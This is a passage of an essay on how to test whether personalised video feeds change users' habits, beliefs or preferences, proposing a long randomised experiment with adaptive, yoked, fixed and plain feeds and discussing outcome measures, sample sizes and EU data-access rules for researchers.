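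A questionnaire about impaired control would be more useful for assessing the claim of exploitation if it also covered what people had intended to do. Many participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits for themselves, although most of them were probably not ill.

### Screen time and loss of control

Total screen time is a poor measure of loss of control, for the same reason that session length was a poor measure of value in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In a 2025 cohort study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues instead tracked addictive screen use, along with suicidal behaviour and mental health, among young Americans. Gunschera and colleagues cite it among the evidence that scores for addictive use predict poor mental health better than time spent does. ICT&health's *Addictive screen use increases mental health risks in kids* (2026) describes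 research on American children aged 11 and 12 in which uncontrolled and stressful use predicted later problems with mental health and sleep, while total screen time mattered less.

These findings are a good reason not to judge harm by hours alone. But questionnaires about addictive use also ask whether people feel bad without an app or use it to improve their mood. A child who is already unhappy may therefore score higher and be more likely to have mental health problems later, even if the app contributes nothing.

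Comparing each child with herself over time removes some of this problem. HealthDay's *Problematic social media use linked to worsening of ADHD symptoms* (2026) describes a study of 11,286 young people, with five yearly assessments starting at age 9 or 10. When a child's social media use had been more problematic than was usual for that child, parents tended to report more symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) later. Stable differences between children, such as their genes, can't explain this. But a stressful year at school could increase both problematic use and inattention.

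This research rarely separates personalised feeds from the other things young people do on their phones. Psychiatric News' *Problematic social media use associated with ADHD* reports that the ADHD study's measure of problematic use combined TikTok and Snapchat with chats in multiplayer games. A teenager could score highly because she argued with friends late at night, even if no software had chosen what she saw.

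## The study that would settle the question

Most experiments that controlled people's rewards lasted a few minutes or stopped measuring when the rewards stopped. The missing study would give randomly assigned groups different rewards for months, then give everyone the same rewards and measure whether the groups still differ.

Suppose researchers with a short-video app recruit adults who are new to such apps and let them use it as they like for six months. For the next three months, everyone gets a new account and the same plain feed, with clips in random order.

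### Adaptive, yoked, fixed and plain feeds

In the adaptive group, a program learns from each user's behaviour which clips to show and when. It might save a very good clip until the user seems about to leave.

Each member of the yoked group has a partner in the adaptive group and receives the partner's sequence of rewards, whatever she does. The app should copy how good each clip was for the partner, not the clip itself. Otherwise a football fan whose partner loves cookery would get dull clips, and so less reward as well as differently timed reward. If Ben, in the adaptive group, got clips worth 8, 3, 2 and 9 to him, his partner Ana gets clips worth the same to her, judging by ratings she gives in a weekly survey. The amount and variability of their rewards are then equal, but Ben's 9 came just as he was losing interest, while Ana's comes fourth regardless of when she loses interest. Ben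 has to start some weeks before Ana so that his sequence stays ahead of hers, and she needs a new partner if he quits.

A known flaw of yoked designs is that differences between people can produce a difference between the groups. Suppose half of all users leave unless every fifth clip is good, and the other half need only every tenth. The adaptive program learns which kind of user it has. But in a quarter of the pairs, a yoked user who needs every fifth clip to be good gets the schedule of a partner who needed only every tenth, so she leaves early. The adaptive group would then watch more even if the program never responded to anyone's mood. This is acceptable for testing the personalisation claim, because learning a person's usual rate is also personalisation. Researchers who wanted to isolate moment-to-moment timing could pair users who had needed similar rates in a trial fortnight.

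The fixed group gets the best schedule that does not adapt to the individual, because beating a mediocre one would prove little. Finding that schedule would take a contest like the Choice Engineering Competition, run on other users. A fourth group should get the plain feed from the start. Without it, researchers could not detect any lasting change that the adaptive, yoked and fixed feeds had caused equally.

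| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Adaptive against fixed | The effect of personalisation as a whole |
| Adaptive against yoked | The effect of fitting the timing to the individual |
| Yoked against fixed | Mostly the effect of fitting the clips to the individual's tastes |
| Fixed against plain | The effect of a well-designed schedule without personalisation |

Each group also needs its own copy of the recommender, because if the groups shared one that kept learning, one group's behaviour could change what the others saw. The recommender seems to have adapted to the bedtime reminders, although Luo and colleagues estimate that the campaign altered at most one in 400 recommendations.

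Six months is much longer than most tests of recommenders. Holzleitner et al. (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, tested personalisation in the app of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten for just over a month, which is long for news recommendations. Personalisation increased engagement, but they write that measuring its effect on whether readers eventually leave would take much longer, because recommendations have delayed effects.

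### What to measure

The simplest outcome to measure is how much people use the plain feed after the switch. If the adaptive group uses it more than the plain group does, some effect of the adaptive rewards has lasted after they ended. That effect may only be a mistaken belief about the plain feed, so the researchers should tell a random half of each group exactly what the feed contains. If the extra use disappears in that half, a false belief caused it.

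Researchers can also ask users about their beliefs directly. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends asking people for probabilities rather than assuming what they expect. A user could estimate the chance that her next ten minutes will include a clip she really enjoys. If her estimate matches the plain group's but she still watches more than they do, her beliefs about the clips don't explain the extra viewing.

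The devaluation test would check for habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a version for people's own phones. Participants could enter a game at any hour to search for gold worth real money, and found some about once every three entries. The warehouse that stored the gold filled up on the third day for one group and on the tenth for two others, after which searching earned nothing more. Each entry also had a small cost, so anyone thinking about it had a reason to stay away. The equivalent in a video app would be a day when users know that the feed contains only clips they have already seen, and pay a few cents for each visit.

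This test has a poor record in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits. In one, people with more training responded more often whether or not the outcome still mattered. A habit should show up specifically as a failure to stop when the outcome no longer matters. The test can also give false positives. *The evaluation of devaluation* points out that full participants may keep working for food because they plan to eat it later, think it will improve their performance in the experiment, or are bored. A user might likewise open an app full of old clips to see a favourite again, so researchers would have to check that the old clips had lost their appeal. They could also use a subtler measure from *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, which is how much people slow down when an outcome's value changes, even if they choose correctly.

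Researchers can measure what the plain feed is worth to a user by asking for the lowest payment she would accept to give it up for a month, then drawing a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her answer, she receives that amount and loses the feed. Otherwise she keeps the feed. She gains nothing by exaggerating. If the feed is worth $10 to her but she asks for $15, a price of $12 leaves her with a $10 feed when she could have had $12. Every group must price the same plain feed, since people could ask more for the adaptive one simply because it is better.

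Effort, such as how many times a user will tap the screen to get ten more minutes, is closer to a measure of the app's pull in the moment. If effort rises but the price and reported liking do not, the result would resemble wanting without liking, which the four-week chatbot trial looked for with ratings of sadness.

To measure liking itself, the study should have all groups rate the same clips without knowing who or what selected them, because that knowledge could affect their ratings. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw a music recommender's prediction of whether they would like a song, heard the song and then rated it. The predictions influenced their ratings, particularly when they trusted the recommender, even though they already liked or disliked the songs.

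The last outcome is the user's considered judgement. Before the study, each participant writes down how much time she would want to spend on the app and what she would not want to lose to it. Six months later she sees a record of what she did, says whether she would choose it again, and decides whether the app should be locked during the evenings next month. The researchers should decide in advance whether to judge by her earlier or her later standard, but report results for both.

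### What each explanation predicts

The table compares people who had one of the optimised feeds with the plain group, after everyone has switched to the plain feed.

| Outcome | Changed beliefs | Habit | Changed utility | No lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the first days | Higher | Higher | Higher | Same |
| Use after accurate information | Same | Higher, then fading | Higher | Same |
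| Visits when there are only old clips | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Payment asked by informed users | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
| Effort by informed users | Same | Same or higher | Higher | Same |
| Ratings of the same clips | Same | Same | Same or higher | Same |
| Judgement of the extra use | Regret once informed | Regret | Approval by present standards | No extra use to judge |

The payment row is the most informative, because only a changed utility function should raise the payment. Effort is harder to interpret, because people might tap out of habit when the task is in their usual app.

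A real result would probably have several causes. Suppose the adaptive group at first watches the plain feed 10 minutes a day longer than the plain group does, but the gap is only 6 minutes among informed users and shrinks to 2 after three months. False beliefs would then explain about 4 of the original 10 minutes, and something that fades, such as habit, would explain another 4. The last 2 minutes might reflect a changed utility function, if those users also ask for more money to give up the feed.

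### How psychologists measure a change in preferences

Economists usually infer preferences from choices that require people to give something up, such as the payment test. Psychologists have a different method, the free-choice paradigm of 1956, in which people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, and for decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

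In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that the ratings could move apart without any change in preference. Suppose a woman rates two posters 5 out of 10, but her ratings are rough, and her true liking is 5.4 for one and 4.6 for the other. She will probably choose the poster she already likes more, and when she rates them again, the ratings will average 5.4 and 4.6.

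Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that this mathematical proof was incorrect, although part of the result can be recovered. They add that ratings also move apart in experiments where people choose blind, so their choices can't reveal a preference. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing itself affects preferences.

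Comparing heavy and light users of an app has the same weakness as the original paradigm, but random assignment avoids it. Choices can also change preferences, so the study's own tests, which require choices, could change participants' preferences. Every group must therefore take the same tests, and some participants should take them only at the end.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more formal measure of induced change, the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have under two different systems. When preferences can't be observed, the distance can be measured between the choices people make in a fixed situation. In the missing study, researchers could offer all groups the same evening menu of clips, a book or an early night, and compare how often each group picked each option. This would be a useful summary of how much people had changed, but it couldn't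 distinguish changed preferences from habits, which also alter choices. The distance also has no direction, so half of a group moving from sleep to clips would count the same as half moving from clips to sleep.

### Can behaviour reveal a utility function?

There is a deeper objection to all these measures. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. If π is what she would do in every situation, then

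p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any behaviour can be matched to any reward function by some planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. A woman who watches clips every night may want clips and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want sleep and always do the opposite of what would get it. Or she may want nothing, and watch clips because that is what she does. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour, so no experiment on her can tell them apart.

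Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the last two descriptions, absurd as they seem, by choosing the simplest one. "She does what she does" is simpler than any realistic account of her biases, and reversing both her wants and her planner adds almost no complexity. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. They conclude that inferring preferences takes "normative assumptions", which we can't get from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

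To prove that a utility function had changed, the missing study would have to assume that a calm, informed person who is away from cues tends to choose what she wants, and that the rewards did not alter this tendency. That is a fairly modest assumption. The researchers wouldn't need to know exactly how people make decisions, because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. A critic could still say that six months of clips had changed how people answer questions about money, rather than what they want. To test this, the researchers could also ask how much people would need to be paid to give up coffee for a month. If the groups gave the same amount for coffee but different amounts for clips, the critic's explanation would be much less plausible.

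### How many people

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 from 2(1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

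| Effect (d) | People per group | Recruits per group if a quarter drop out | Recruits for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 533 | 2,133 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,133 | 8,533 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,533 | 34,133 |
| 0.033 | 14,400 | 19,200 | 76,800 |

The Fitbit messages had an effect of about 0.1 while people were still receiving them. The effect of paying people to use their phones less fell to a third once the payments stopped. If an effect of 0.1 shrank as much, it would fall to 0.033, and the study would need nine times as many people to detect it. A study with 1,600 people per group could therefore show that personalised rewards work while people receive them, but be far too small to show that the effect lasts.

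Testing several outcomes requires a stricter threshold. At the 1% level, the 16 in the sample-size formula rises to about 23, which means 2,300 people per group for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Adjusting for a measure taken before the study, such as total phone use, roughly halves the number of people needed if that measure correlates at 0.7 with the final outcome. Recruiting more people does not help if people drop out of the groups for different reasons. If the users who feel most hooked leave the adaptive group, those who remain will look healthier than the full group would have.

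These numbers would be very expensive for a university and trivial for a company that tests its recommenders on millions of users.

### Removing personalisation instead of adding it

If the changed-utility and exploitation claims are true, the study would harm some of its participants, and an ethics committee might reasonably reject it. Researchers could exclude people with a history of addiction, check everyone's sleep and mood each month, and withdraw anyone who was getting worse. But these precautions would remove the people most likely to show the effect.

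The alternative is to recruit people who already have a personalised feed and remove the personalisation for a random half, so that nobody gets a riskier feed than before. However, a null result would be ambiguous. The two groups would want clips equally if personalisation had permanently changed what people want, but also if it had never changed anything.

A better design would randomise people when they first open an account, giving some the company's ordinary feed and others a feed without personalisation. The study would expose the first group to no additional risk, because they would have got the ordinary feed anyway. People in the other group would never have had personalised rewards from that app. The study would need the company's cooperation.

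Researchers in the European Union could study what happens when people switch to a feed that does not use profiling. Very large platforms must already offer at least one such version of each recommender under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Researchers could pay a random half of their participants to switch. Suppose the payment raises the share who switch from 5% to 65%, and average use in the paid group falls by 6 minutes a day. If the payment affects use only by making people switch, the 60% of participants who switched because of it cut their use by an average of about 10 minutes a day.

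The effect of switching could be large. Luo and colleagues cite research in which switching to a chronological feed, or leaving Facebook, reduced use and engagement by 20 to 50%. But this comparison has no yoked group, and it would exaggerate what personalisation adds because a chronological feed is unlikely to be the best fixed schedule.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) recommend that platforms present the profiled and non-profiled options equally, without nudging users towards the profiled one. They also recommend that platforms stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on. If platforms comply, the recommender will have out-of-date information about users who return to the personalised feed after three months. Low use in the first weeks after their return might then reflect worse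 recommendations rather than a weaker appetite for the feed.

### Access to companies' data

Article 40 of the same law lets researchers apply for data that companies do not publish. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also concern a "systemic risk", which can include serious harm to mental well-being. They apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to decide but can extend the deadline.

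The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers could request, including what each individual saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds. Researchers could use these records to check when a feed shows its best clips, but their right to see data doesn't let them make a company run an experiment.

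Researchers have been able to apply for access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act since 29 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that regulators had still approved none in mid-September, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, and the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application. Bruns adds that the law now covers ChatGPT as a search engine, so researchers may also be able to request data about chatbots.

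The Commission has shown that it will enforce access to data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers that access. However, Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the case concerned public posts, not internal records.

*Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) argues that even complete records show what a system did but not how it affected people. That is true of most of the outcomes in the missing study. A company's records can show how often people came back after it removed a feature, but not what payment they would have accepted to stay away, or whether they were glad to have returned. Researchers could ask for the results of an old A/B test in which some users had less personalisation for months, and use those results to estimate how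 large a new study needs to be. For the new study, they would still have to recruit people who agree to share their records and answer questions about what they want.
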